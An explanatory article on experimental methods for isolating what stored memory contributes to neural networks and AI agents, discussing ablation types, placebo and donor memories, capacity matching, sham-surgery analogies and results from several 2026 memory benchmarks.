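# Isolating the causal role of memory in neural networks: placebo histories and capacity-matched ablations

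## Memory, ablation and placebo in neural networks

The causal role of memory in a neural network is the difference that stored information makes to what the network does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Many networks, and the AI agents built around them, also store information and read it later. Researchers usually estimate how much this information helps by ablation, which means disabling the memory, rerunning the same tests and measuring how far performance falls. Disabling a memory changes more than the available information, so careful experiments add two kinds of control. A placebo history replaces the stored content with something of the same form that is useless for the task. A capacity-matched ablation uses a memoryless system with the same number of parameters, the same training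 and the same amount of computation as the original.

A robot has to fetch a cup from a cabinet with four drawers. Its camera records a person putting the cup in the third drawer. Later, all four drawers are shut and look alike, so the current image doesn't show which one holds the cup, and the robot gets only one try. If the cup is equally likely to be in any drawer, a robot without memory will be right a quarter of the time. A robot that reliably does better must be using information it kept.

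*Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChainBench, a simulated benchmark that follows this plan but has two or three options instead of four. One episode shows which drawer holds the object, further episodes in the same scene add other records, and a final query shows only closed drawers. With two options and no memory, the paper's system chose correctly in 53% of 202 trials, about the rate expected from guessing.

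### Three forms of persistent memory

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines memory as a persistent state that a system writes at some stage, can address later, and that systematically influences its outputs. This definition includes the weights, since training writes facts into them. Experiments that switch a memory off test a narrower kind of persistent memory, which is information the system stores while running and can read later. This kind has three common forms.

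A recurrent state is a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and uses again at the next: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the current input and *h*ₜ is the new state. The list usually has a fixed length and everything the network retains has to share it, so there may be no single number that stands for "third drawer". *Beyond Episodic AI* (2026) describes a network of this type, whose hidden "field" re-enters the computation on the next cycle. With the field in place, the network's exact-retrieval rate was at least 97.6% at every memory load tested, from 1 to 16.

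A learned bank stores separate entries, each with a key that works as an address and a value that holds the content. To read the bank, the network turns its current input into a query *q*, compares *q* with every key *k*ᵢ, and returns either the best-matching values or a weighted average of the values, *r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, with larger weights for more similar keys. The bank is called learned because training shapes how the network produces or reads the entries. In *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) attached a bank to a model that predicts how a video will continue. The bank stores past internal states by camera pose, and a limited number of them are retrieved and fed back into the model through a small trained pathway. When the robot sees the closed cabinet, it would have to retrieve the one entry that shows the cup going in, out of perhaps dozens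 that show the same cabinet.

The third form is plain text. A language model is a network trained to continue text, starting from a prompt. The software around it can paste notes from earlier work into that prompt. The robot's note might read "cup in drawer 3". *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory for coding agents, puts experience from earlier tasks in a marked block just before the new problem. Anyone can read such a note and write a substitute for it. A recurrent state can't be read or replaced so easily, which is a large part of why it is hard to build a good placebo for one.

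### Writing, storing, retrieving and using

For the robot to benefit, it must write a record of what the camera saw, store it until the query, retrieve that record rather than another, and use it, so that its choice of drawer depends on what the record contains. Each step can fail separately, and a system may appear to have a working memory even when one of the steps never happens.

Son, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* that their system was supposed to recall relevant reasoning from earlier questions. It saved a trace of its reasoning on each question to a database but never read any of them back, so both arms of every earlier memory ablation had run without memory. Retrieval was still rare after the repair, because the system recalled a trace only if its numerical summary was similar enough to that of the new question. For 76% of questions,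 no stored trace passed the threshold.

In ChainBench, Luo and colleagues had the system fetch the single record that looked most like the current scene, and it fetched the informative one in none of 211 trials. That record was in the store, but the other episodes took place in the same scene, so appearance was a poor guide to which record mattered. Storage can also fail when a system keeps outdated records. One configuration that did so chose correctly in none of the 97 trials with rewritten facts.

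Use of a memory is the hardest step to establish, because a model can make the same choice with or without the right note in its prompt. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Observation to Intervention* that neural activity during recall might help to store or retrieve a memory, but might also signal confidence or prepare a response. Experimenters cannot tell these apart by observation alone, so they have to change the activity and see what happens to behaviour. They can do this far more precisely in an artificial network, and can rerun the same trial afterwards.

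### Ablation and capacity

Ablation means removing or disabling part of a system to find out what that part contributes. A null-memory intervention is any change meant to leave a system without useful memory, such as blocking the reading step, blanking the notes or resetting a recurrent state.

An experimenter can remove a text memory by emptying the file, but the later layers of a network generally require a vector of a certain length, so some numbers have to replace the memory. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the average of the network's values over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the network's values from another input, usually one drawn at random. Tiwari and colleagues did something close to all three in WorldMem, a network that generates Minecraft video. They replaced the retrieved content with zeros, with the average of the content retrieved in the same scene, and with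 a real memory from a different trajectory. The choice matters because a network can perform badly on values unlike any in its training.

Removing a memory also tends to remove capacity, which here means the number of parameters a system has, the training those parameters received, and the computation the system carries out when in use. A learned bank comes with extra trained layers for reading it. Text notes add no parameters, but they lengthen the prompt, and the model has to process every added word. Son and colleagues measured one part of this overhead. Turning recall on raised the peak size of the model's working cache, which holds intermediate results for each piece of text in the prompt, by only 0.368 mebibytes, or about 2%. A bank with large reading layers could add much more, and a researcher who compares "memory on" with "memory off" without checking for this will attribute the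 effect of the added capacity to the stored information. Luo and colleagues make the general criticism in their abstract that ablations of memory change information and computation together.

### What a placebo controls for

Doctors faced this problem long before computer scientists did. A patient who improves after an operation may have improved because of the anaesthetic, the incision, the nursing care or the experience of having had surgery, rather than what the surgeon did inside the body. Sham surgery keeps everything except the step being tested. In one trial of a treatment for Parkinson's disease, surgeons implanted embryonic dopamine cells through holes in the skull. *Reporting Methods of Blinding in Randomized Trials Assessing Nonpharmacological Treatments* reports that patients in the control group also received local anaesthesia and four drill holes through the frontal bone, but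 the surgeons stopped at the membrane around the brain. The drilling therefore could not explain a difference between the two groups.

Basile, Templer and colleagues (2020), in *Preserved visual memory and relational cognition performance in monkeys*, tested whether memory depends on the hippocampus, a brain structure that most theories treat as essential to it. They injected a toxin that killed hippocampal cells in five rhesus monkeys and compared them with five matched monkeys that had no operation. They found no robust impairment over a long battery of memory and reasoning tests. The lesioned monkeys did worse on a test of the order in which images had appeared, but only in the first session after surgery. Because the control monkeys had no sham operation, the comparison cannot show whether this brief deficit came from the loss of hippocampal cells or from the surgery itself.

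The loss of hippocampal tissue might explain that dip, if other regions took over quickly. Basile and colleagues consider this possibility, and also that the result was due to chance. But the anaesthetic, the injections or an incomplete recovery would explain it too, because the comparison monkeys went through none of these. The study also tested the same animals before and after surgery, but this doesn't separate the effects of the operation from those of the lesion, since the animals received both at once. The lack of an operated control group matters less for the main finding. The lesion and operation together did no lasting damage to performance, so neither did any on its own, unless one offset the other. Using an unoperated control is a much bigger problem when performance falls than when it holds steady, and researchers usually report a fall in memory ablations.

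A sham group makes a fall in performance easier to interpret. In *Lesion of the hippocampus selectively enhances LEC's activity during recognition memory*, experimenters trained animals to tell familiar odours from new ones, then lesioned the hippocampus in one group and gave the other a sham operation. Both groups practised again until the sham group regained its earlier accuracy. At that point the sham group scored 85.0% and the lesioned group 68.3%, compared with roughly 85% for each before surgery. The sham group's recovery is partly built into the design, since practice continued until it happened, but the gap between the groups is not. Because both groups had an operation, having one cannot explain the gap.

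The effect of the procedure itself varies, and experimenters cannot assume that it is either negligible or large. *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* pools three trials, with 556 participants, that included both a sham group and a group with no operation. Outcomes in the two groups differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.51. This interval is compatible with no sham effect and with a fairly substantial one.

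A sham operation can also fail to control for damage done in reaching the target. In 1978 the neuroscientist Mort Mishkin described severe memory loss in monkeys after removal of the hippocampus and the amygdala, a neighbouring structure. Murray (2024), in *Quality Controls*, explains that surgeons in the 1980s had to remove the cortex underneath these structures to reach them. When her group removed that cortex on both sides as a control, the monkeys became profoundly impaired on the same test. Later toxin lesions that spared the cortex confirmed that its removal had caused the entire loss. A sham operation that only opened the skull would not have revealed this. The corresponding worry in a neural network is that switching off a memory bank also idles the layers that read it, which capacity matching is meant to address.

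### Placebo histories and donor memories

A placebo history is a substitute memory that keeps the form, amount and delivery of the real one but lacks the information the task needs. If the robot's real note is "The cup is in drawer 3", a placebo might be "The cabinet is made of oak", with about the same length and the same place in the prompt. This matches the Parkinson's sham, in which patients got the drilling without the cells. In a sham lesion, the surgeon operates but leaves the hippocampus in, and the equivalent for a neural network is to take out the system's own memory and put it back unchanged.

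A donor memory is a real memory from another episode, user or scene that the experimenter puts in place of the system's own. It is realistic because the system itself produced it, but it may contain a wrong answer. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), two robot policies (the networks that select a robot's actions) received the history of an episode with the opposite target. Each policy failed in all 48 trials, committing to the donor's target every time. This is strong evidence that the memory's content affects which target these policies choose, but the failure rate is a poor estimate of how they would do with no useful memory, because a policy that guessed would sometimes have been right.

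With four drawers, a robot that gets an irrelevant note and guesses will be right 25% of the time, while one that trusts a donor memory naming a wrong drawer will never be right. If the experimenter picks donors at random from episodes in which the cup was equally often in each drawer, one donor in four will name the correct drawer by chance, and the trusting robot will also be right 25% of the time. It then scores the same as a robot that ignores its memory, and the experimenter can tell them apart only by recording which drawer each robot opened.

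The literature has no settled vocabulary for these controls. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of how AI agents choose news sources to cite, uses a "houseplant memory" and calls it a placebo. Across six models, it made no detectable difference to any of five measures of citation. Two individual models seemed to react to it, at unadjusted *p* values of about 0.02, but with that many models and measures, one or two such results would turn up by chance. *VibeMemBench* uses an "irrelevant-memory control" of six sentences on topics such as dumplings, the weather and a cat on a sofa. Tiwari and colleagues distinguish "wrong" memories, which are real but belong to another scene, place or object, from "identity-free" ones, which they construct without test-specific information. *Beyond Episodic AI* substitutes an "unrelated" recurrent field.

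"Shuffled" is the name most likely to mislead, because it suggests scrambled content but often means intact content in the wrong place. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate a group of simulated agents, has a "shuffled-content control" that gives each agent the recorded reasoning of another agent from the same date and round. The model in that control also trains on the swapped histories, so it could learn to ignore them. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) keeps the trained model unchanged and, partway through a task, replaces the memory files with files of matched length from a different task of the same kind. The irrelevant passage in *VibeMemBench* is not matched for length, so it differs from the real memory in amount as well as content.

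## Why switching memory off does not measure what its contents are worth

An agent answers 80 of 100 test questions with its memory on and 50 with it off. It is tempting to conclude that the stored information was worth 30 correct answers. That would follow if the information were the only thing that changed, and it almost never is. The argument has three premises:

1. Switching a memory off changes the available content, the amount of computation, the kind of values the network receives and the timing, all together.
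2. A difference between two scores gives the effect of one of these only if the experimenter held the others fixed or showed that they don't matter.
3. A null-memory intervention that nobody has validated does neither.

So the difference of 30 measures the effect of the whole package.

### What else changes

Deleting the robot's note about the cup removes the drawer number, but it also gives the model less text to process. Switching off a learned memory bank idles the layers that read it and may give later layers values outside the range they received in training. A model also processes a shorter prompt faster. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger context can increase delays and failed deliveries, so removing a memory may reduce both.

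These side effects can be large enough to measure. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer each question twice, with and without a stored page from a web agent's earlier browsing. Both prompts also contained the same four unrelated pages, so the model never faced an empty context. When they paired stored pages with randomly chosen questions, adding the page corrected 11.8% of the answers that had been wrong and spoiled 14.5% of those that had been right. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain this, because repeated runs within the session agreed on all 1,157 pairs in the main experiment. Moving the page within the prompt changed the verdict (helped, hurt or unchanged) for 10% of pairs.

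Some of the randomly paired pages happened to contain the answer, and those helped more often than the rest (15.5% against 10.1%). The figures are therefore upper limits on the effect of inserting irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of matching length, and they acknowledge that their verdict on any single pair does not separate the effect of the page's information from the effect of inserting a page at all.

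The second premise is ordinary experimental logic. *MemDelta* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate agent memory, varies one factor in each of its six comparisons and does not credit memory quality alone when a conclusion depends on several details changing at once. An alternative to holding everything else fixed is to compare two effects of the same page. Yang and colleagues compare a page's effect on questions it answers with its effect on similar questions it doesn't answer, and find a difference of 33 percentage points (95% interval 21 to 46). If inserting a page shifts results on both kinds of question by the same amount on average, the shift cancels. This is still an assumption, but a milder one than assuming no shift.

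The third premise applies only to interventions that nobody has checked. An experimenter who shows that the rest of the network works normally when zeros replace a memory has already done part of the work needed to measure what the memory's contents contribute.

### The argument in potential outcomes

A potential outcome is the result that a trial would have under a given treatment, whether or not anyone runs it that way. Let *Y*(*c*, *k*, *d*, *t*) be a system's score on a trial, where *c* stands for the memory's content, *k* for computation, *d* for the input distribution and *t* for timing. Each is 1 if it is as in the intact system and 0 if it is as in the system with its memory off. A switch-off experiment measures the memory benefit,

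*B* = E[*Y*(1,1,1,1)] − E[*Y*(0,0,0,0)],

where E is the average over trials. The content-specific effect is what the system loses when only the task-relevant content changes:

*C* = E[*Y*(1,1,1,1)] − E[*Y*(0,1,1,1)].

Subtracting *C* from *B* leaves

*B* − *C* = E[*Y*(0,1,1,1)] − E[*Y*(0,0,0,0)].

This remainder is what computation, input distribution and timing contribute when the content is useless. The memory benefit equals the content-specific effect only if the remainder is zero. An experimenter can measure *C* by running the system with a placebo history to try to observe *Y*(0,1,1,1), or can try to show that the remainder is zero. The most direct way to show that is also to run the placebo, because *Y*(0,1,1,1) appears in both expressions. Tiwari and colleagues report a related quantity, benefit recovery, which is the share of the benefit that remains under a substitute memory.

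In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. An experimenter can run the same network on the same trial with its memory on and then off, but this still leaves fourteen of the sixteen possible combinations unobserved, including *Y*(0,1,1,1). Repeating the two runs a thousand times makes the estimate of *B* more precise but doesn't help estimate *C*.

The four factors are less separable than the notation makes them look. New content changes the numbers inside a network, so *d* = 1 can only mean that the new numbers are of a familiar kind. Content may also be worthless to a system that cannot read it.

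### The parts need not add up

Leave input distribution and timing aside, and suppose that a researcher could vary content and capacity separately. The scores are invented.

| | With the extra capacity | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **With the content** | 80 | 50 |
| **Without the content** | 60 | 50 |

The top right cell might be a system that receives the stored records but has no trained layers for reading them. The content adds 20 points when the capacity is present (80 − 60) and nothing when it is absent (50 − 50). Both figures are correct, but the switch-off experiment compares 80 with 50 and gives 30, which matches neither.

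Adding each part alone to the bare system gains 0 points for content and 10 for capacity, which accounts for only 10 of the full system's 30-point gain. The other 20 are an interaction, a gain that appears only when both parts are present. Removing each part alone from the full system lowers the score by 20 points for content and 30 for capacity. These losses add up to 50 because both include the interaction. Averaging over the two orders in which the parts can be added assigns 10 points to content and 20 to capacity, but this split is a convention that no experiment could show to be wrong.

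Lin and colleagues give a stark example in which a memory holds the answer to a yes-or-no question and a model, called the reader, uses that memory. A reader that always gives the same reply is wrong half the time, whether the memory is empty or full. A capable reader is wrong half the time with an empty memory and never with a full one. If a developer fills the memory and then upgrades the reader, all the improvement appears at the upgrade, whereas if the reader is upgraded first, it all appears when the memory is filled.

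Their measurements show the opposite kind of interaction. On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, a DeepSeek model scored 0.080 with no history, 0.388 with a short ledger of notes, 0.410 with passages that a keyword search found in the original chats, and 0.598 with both. The ledger added 0.308 on its own but only 0.188 on top of the passages, presumably because the two often held the same facts. Anyone who reports the ledger's value as a single number therefore has to say what else the model was given.

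### A network that lost more than information

Ablation can reduce a network's performance by more than the loss of information accounts for. Showing this requires calculating how well a system could do with the remaining information, which is rarely possible for natural tasks. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model for an invented world where they could make this calculation. They were studying global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it reaches many specialised processes through a shared broadcast and those processes use it. The experiment is informative even for readers who reject the theory.

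Each world has four objects, four people and four places. One module of the network reads records of who holds each object, and another reads records of where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the network needs the holder from the first set of records and that person's location from the second. For each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the modules go through four rounds of reading their records and writing messages. The network mixes each round's messages into a broadcast that every module receives in the next round. The modules can't exchange information any other way.

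He and Wu disabled the broadcast by replacing it with zeros, with the average broadcast for the same kind of question, or with the broadcast from a different, randomly chosen world. They also calculated the expected score of an ideal predictor given the question and the answering module's own records, but nothing from the other module. The table shows how many of 512 two-step questions each of four trained models answered correctly, with the last column averaged over three draws.

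| Model | Intact | Ideal predictor without the broadcast | Zeros | Average | Different world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 332 | 271 | 117 | 115 | 114 |
| A2 | 332 | 271 | 120 | 120 | 108 |
| B1 | 360 | 238 | 129 | 131 | 120 |
| B2 | 404 | 238 | 140 | 118 | 114 |

The ablated scores are all 98 to 163 answers below the ideal predictor's. Replacing the broadcast with zeros, averages or a broadcast from a different world gave similar results, so the shortfall isn't specific to zeros. The three substitutes differed more on questions that one module can answer alone. Zeros and averages changed those scores by at most 17 answers in either direction, while a broadcast from a different world lowered them by 8 to 76. These questions don't require the broadcast, so the larger loss probably comes from what the substituted broadcast added.

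He and Wu conclude that the models learned to depend on the broadcast more than the architecture requires. But part of the shortfall may arise because these models answer only 65% to 79% of the questions even when intact, so they were unlikely to make perfect use of whatever was left. Four models with more training, which answer 98% when intact, still fell 119 to 147 answers short. However, the ideal predictor also exploits statistical regularities in the test worlds, which lets it beat the roughly 128 correct answers expected from blind guessing among four options. The ablated models scored close to 128, and a network that had never had a broadcast might not have done much better.

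A variant of the network removes most of this doubt. He and Wu let the answering module read both sets of records, so that it could in principle answer every question without the broadcast. Four such models answered 2,002 of 2,048 questions correctly when intact and 458 when the broadcast was set to zero. The answering module still had access to all the information it needed, so missing information cannot explain the drop of 75 percentage points. The module had learned to look up its own records using the name that the broadcast supplies, so the lookup failed without that name.

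Training could have produced a different solution. In two other models, trained on a different task with the same two-step structure, a single module read all the records and learned to chain its own lookups. Setting the broadcast to zero changed none of their 2,048 answers.

A fall in accuracy also does not show what the content does. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly with the broadcast, but only 45 and 121 without it. The researchers then replaced the messages about who holds the football with messages from a donor world. Jeff has the football in the original world, while in the donor world Bill has it and is in the kitchen. In such cases, one model gave the donor world's answer, "kitchen", so the sending module had worked out the answer and the receiver passed it on. The other model gave Bill's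 location from the receiver's own records, so its receiver had used the message to identify Bill and then looked up where he was.

To find out how such a clue acts in their main models, the researchers independently varied the broadcast and the queries with which the receiver searches its records. The answer that combines the donor's message with the receiver's records appeared in 0.4% of cases with neither changed, 0.4% with only the broadcast changed, 97.2% with only the queries changed and 97.2% with both changed. The two changes practically don't interact, so here their separate effects do add up to the combined effect. The researchers could establish this only because they tested all four combinations.

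The ablated component is a broadcast, not a memory store. The network clears the broadcast and all its internal states before each new token. The records are closer to a memory, and the ablation left them intact. The result still bears on persistent memory, because training can make later layers rely on what they read from a store, just as it made these modules rely on a broadcast. Removing the store may then disrupt processing that never needed its content.

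The size of the shortfall doesn't carry over to agents with notes. It was measured in models of about 7 million parameters on an artificial task, and the limit on what an ablated model could achieve holds only if no other channel connects the modules. An agent with notes usually has other routes to the same facts, such as the conversation still in its prompt. The experiment also doesn't cover faults that take time to develop, such as outdated records.

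### Value relative to an empty memory

Lin and colleagues define the value of memory as the loss it avoids, where a higher loss means a worse decision. Let *R*\*(*M*) be the lowest expected loss that any permitted reader could reach with memory *M*, and *R*\*(∅) the lowest with an empty memory. The memory's potential value is *V*\*(*M*) = *R*\*(∅) − *R*\*(*M*). Its realized value for a particular reader π is *V*π(*M*) = *R*(π, ∅) − *R*(π, *M*), which is that reader's loss with an empty memory minus its loss with *M*. A switch-off experiment estimates realized value, provided the off arm is the same reader with an empty memory.

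Potential and realized value differ by how far the reader falls short of the best possible in each condition. Write *G*(*M*) for the shortfall with the memory and *G*(∅) for the shortfall without it. Then

*V*π(*M*) = *V*\*(*M*) − *G*(*M*) + *G*(∅).

A model that uses its memory badly lowers the memory's measured value, and one that copes badly with an empty memory raises it. He and Wu's figures illustrate both effects, if one treats the broadcast as the memory for the sake of the arithmetic. An ideal predictor with both sets of records would answer all 512 questions. For model A1, it would answer 271 without the broadcast, so the information in the broadcast was worth 512 − 271 = 241 answers. A1 was 180 answers short of the ideal when intact and 154 short when ablated, so the measured fall was 241 − 180 + 154 = 215. This is fairly close to 241 only because two large errors nearly cancelled.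 One of the models with more training answered 508 questions when intact and 108 when ablated, a fall of 400, although the information was worth only 512 − 238 = 274 answers to an ideal predictor.

The definition doesn't isolate the effect of stored content, and Lin and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say a comparison that uses the same reader and access rules supports a claim about the memory's effect under those conditions, but attributing that effect to storage, retrieval or reading requires further controls. Their ledger can add as much as 4,096 bytes of text to a prompt that otherwise has none, so the gains they report over an empty memory reflect the combined effect of the stored content and the longer prompt.

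### When the package is the right thing to measure

A company deciding whether to ship a memory feature may not care why it helps, only whether users get better answers. Longer prompts and extra delay come with the feature, so the company has good reason to measure the package effect, which includes them. But the off arm must then be the system the company would otherwise deploy. The company would probably retrain the network without a memory, or perhaps put the whole history in the prompt, rather than deploy a network with its memory zeroed out.

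Whether a memory appears to help can depend on the alternative it is compared with. On LongMemEval-S, the DeepSeek model with both ledger and retrieved passages scored 0.518 higher than the same model with no history, but 0.070 lower than the same model with the complete history in its prompt, which scored 0.668. The memory also used slightly more input than the full history, about 115,700 tokens compared with 113,700, because the benchmark asks one question per history and all the tokens used to write the ledger count toward that question. LoCoMo, another benchmark in the same study, has nearly 200 questions per history. There the model scored slightly higher with the memory than with the full history (0.552 against 0.535) and used about 7% of the input.

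### When switching memory off changes nothing

If switching memory off leaves the score unchanged, the result is no easier to interpret than a fall. A note might add ten correct answers through its content and lose ten by making the prompt longer. The reader may also fail to use the content. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a memory holds one of the two facts that a plan depends on. A good reader could use that fact to reduce its expected loss from 3/8 to 1/4. A reader that falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing has an expected loss of 3/8 with or without the memory. The zero difference correctly measures the memory's effect on that reader, but it is not evidence that the memory lacks useful content.

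Redundancy can have the same effect, and He and Wu deliberately built a case of it. They gave the two record-reading modules a second route for exchanging information and set the broadcast to zero on half of the training examples, so the models learned to manage without it. Two such models then lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the broadcast was set to zero, but 96 and 84 when it was replaced with the broadcast from another world. Transplanting a single message from a donor world changed 76 and 134 answers to the one that follows from combining the message with the receiver's records, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The models were using the broadcast although they could mostly do without it, so testing with zeros alone would have made it seem to barely matter.

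A similar result appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model that had to look up a locker code under a name it had produced earlier. Replacing the internal trace of that name with an average reduced correct answers only from 100 to 69 of 128, while transplanting the trace of a different name changed 72 of the 128 answers.

The small loss from switching the memory off helps someone decide whether to delete a redundant memory to save money, but it does not show whether a false entry in that memory could change what the system does.

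### Tasks that require memory, and circular lesions

In a task like the robot's, any success beyond guessing must come from stored information, so an intact robot that scores above chance has already been shown to use its memory. But how far the score falls when memory is switched off depends on what the robot does without it. A robot that guesses will still find the cup 25% of the time, while one that freezes when its notes are blank never will. The measured benefit is therefore 25 points larger for the robot that freezes, even if both had the same notes and used them equally well.

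A lesion can also be circular, because its outcome follows from how the experimenter built the system. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) discusses this problem in its own experiment, which uses a simple simulated agent that doesn't learn. A recurrent loop keeps a sensory signal going after the stimulus ends, through the update *X*ₜ = *d* *X*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *d*) *N*ₜ, where *N*ₜ is the current signal and *d* sets how much of the past remains. At the third step, a lesion cut the loop's feedback and set *d* to zero, while a sham lesion left both alone. Over the next 150 steps, the total signal was 20.3% lower with the lesion than with the sham, and 27.9% lower in a version with added variables for pleasantness and arousal. A baseline agent without the loop showed no change.

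With *d* at zero, *X*ₜ no longer depends on its own past, so some loss of persistence was almost certain, and the baseline had no loop to lesion. Sanyal accepts this criticism and treats the lesion mainly as a check that the loop works as designed and that the persistence has no incidental cause. Sanyal gives more weight to a less predictable finding, that a persistent signal didn't by itself make the agent cautious. After contact with a hazard, the version with pleasantness and arousal kept planning evasive turns for about 90 steps, while the version with only the loop stopped after 5, like the baseline.

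A memory ablation can't show what the memory is worth if the outcome measure only restates what the ablation does. For example, if an agent can no longer quote its notes after the experimenter blanks the file, this confirms that the agent was reading that file, which is a useful check. To learn what the notes are worth, the experimenter needs an outcome that could have stayed the same without them, such as how many bugs a coding agent fixes.

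## Setting up a comparison that memory can affect

The memory must also be able to change the outcome. If none of an agent's notes are relevant to the bug it is fixing, or if it never opens the notes file, then real notes, a placebo and an empty file will all give the same score. An experimenter can guard against this before writing any substitute memory by deciding exactly where and when to intervene, choosing a task that depends on the past, confirming that the memory can reach the model, and keeping everything else the same.

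### Where and when to intervene

The memory interface is where stored information enters the rest of the system. With the robot's notes, the experimenter could delete the note from the file, make the search return nothing, or let the search run and remove the note from the prompt before the model reads it. Deleting the note tests storage, search and use together, while removing it from the prompt tests only use. If the search would never have found the note, deleting it changes nothing, but pasting it into the prompt might change a lot.

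Yang and colleagues pasted pages directly into the prompt, so their results show how much a page helps once the model has it. When they tested retrieval separately, an ordinary similarity search placed only 40% of the pages containing answers in its top ten (chance was about 1%), so an agent relying on this search would miss most of them.

The comparison also depends on when the memory is switched off. A robot whose memory is off from the start of an episode may look around differently, and so reach the cabinet having seen different things. Switching the memory off only at the final query gives both conditions the same past. Switching it off from the start also captures memory's effects earlier in the episode, which a designer may well want to know, but the robot may then face different final situations in the two conditions.

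*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a preregistered test of a coding assistant that keeps records of what its team has already built. For 14 days, the system will stop inserting records into prompts but will still detect relevant records and log each insertion it would have made, to measure how often the memory could have mattered. The outcome is the number of sessions that start rebuilding something a suppressed record describes. No rebuilds despite at least five suppressed records would count against the memory. Two or more rebuilds would count in its favour if the preceding 14 days had fewer at a similar volume of work. Any other result would be inconclusive.

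### A task that depends on the past

In ChainBench, the drawers are closed, so a robot must rely on what it saw earlier. Luo and colleagues also used Remember Color, a task that shows the colour cue again on the second attempt. Clearing outdated records before that attempt made no detectable difference, but the robot could get the answer from what it was currently seeing, so we can learn little about the memory from this result.

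It is harder to tell whether the past matters in natural tasks. Yang and colleagues found that stored material, even when supplied in full, had no measurable effect on SciCode (scientific programming problems) or SWE-bench Verified (fixes to real software). The null result doesn't show whether the material was irrelevant, already covered by the problem statements, or more than the model could apply.

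Yang and colleagues picked pages whose text the benchmark's own scorer would accept as a correct answer. They did this without looking at any model's output, because picking the tasks on which memory turned out to help would be circular. Since this method uses the correct answers, they also asked a language model to judge, without seeing those answers, whether a page contained the information that a question asked for. The model picked 32 page-question pairs that the first method had missed. Adding the page raised accuracy on these from 15.6% to 50.0%, while accuracy on 42 control pairs went from 14.3% to 11.9%. The judge was the same model as the reader, so it may have favoured pages that this model can easily use.

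They also hid the test questions from the model that wrote the memories. If that model had access to the questions, it could write the answers into the memories, and the memory benefit would then show only that a model can read back a stored answer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that freezing the memories afterwards doesn't fix this, since the answers are already in them.

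A further check is to give the model the right evidence and see whether it can do the task at all. *MemTrace* (2026) did this for 80 cases, of which memory systems had solved 16.9% on average, and the model answered 82.5% correctly. The 16.9% is low partly because half of the cases were selected from those that all 13 systems had failed. The 82.5% is more useful because it suggests that the model could usually have answered if it had received the evidence.

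Tasks that don't need memory are still worth including as negative controls. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) removed one part of a robot's memory at a time and compared 800 matched episodes over sixteen tasks for each removal. Without its stored route, the robot's success rate fell by 90 points on PatternLock and 46 on RouteStick, both of which depend on the route. Among tasks that don't use the removed part, the largest change was a 16-point fall on ButtonUnmaskSwap, where the robot never forms a route memory. That fall must be due to chance or a side effect of the removal. With about 50 episodes per task, 16 points is about eight episodes, so a fall of that size on another task would be weak evidence that the task needs the route.

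### Eight comparisons with memory on and off

Son and colleagues chose their interface carefully but tested it on tasks that made little use of the memory. In their system, several agents break a question into parts, find evidence, reason about it, criticise the reasoning and write an answer. The database that stores traces of earlier reasoning also filters evidence for the current question, and they switched off only the storage and recall of traces.

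Before each arm, the researchers cleared the stored traces but left the evidence in place. They also sent one query with memory on and one with memory off, and required the recall step to appear in the first and be absent from the second. Checking only the memory-off query would not have been enough, because an unconfigured database also returns nothing.

Both arms answered 100 questions from each of eight datasets, which covered multi-step factual questions, long documents and graduate-level multiple choice. The researchers compared the two arms' results on each question. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher with memory on, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +4.6. This interval makes a benefit of more than about 5 points unlikely, but is compatible with no benefit or slight harm.

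Most of the 0.015 overall gain comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the gain was 0.090. The other seven datasets averaged about 0.004. On GPQA, the system returned no answer to 11 questions with memory off and to one with memory on, and each missing answer scored zero. Excluding questions that went unanswered in either arm reduces the GPQA gain to 0.023 and the overall gain to 0.003.

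Son and colleagues argue that a null result was almost inevitable in this experiment. These benchmarks provide the evidence needed for each question and score each question separately, so nothing learned on one question is meant to help with another. The most useful trace would come from the same question in an earlier run, but that trace contains the system's previous answer, so a fair test has to delete it. After this reset, the system can recall only its reasoning about other, unrelated questions. They call the null result structural because it follows from the design of the benchmark and the reset rather than from the quality of the memory.

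They add that a non-zero memory effect on such a benchmark is more likely to be an artifact than a finding. This is plausible for remembered facts but seems too strong for memory in general. A trace from one question might show how to format an answer or approach a type of exam problem, and either could help with another question that shares no facts with it. Their evidence also comes from one system built by one team, as they acknowledge. Still, anyone who reports a gain on independent questions should be able to explain what the system could have learned from one question that would help with the next.

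### Reachable and unreachable questions

In a clinical trial, an intention-to-treat estimate compares everyone assigned to a drug with everyone assigned to the control, including patients who never took what they were given. The 0.015 is an estimate of this kind, because it covers every question in the memory-on arm whether or not recall could return anything. For six of the datasets, the researchers reran the system's similarity rule on each question, counting only traces from earlier in the same run. Recall was reachable for 136 of 575 answered questions, or 24%. If memory makes no difference to the rest, then

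overall effect = share reachable × effect on reachable questions.

A 10-point benefit on the reachable questions would therefore appear as only 2.4 points overall, which this experiment could not have distinguished from zero.

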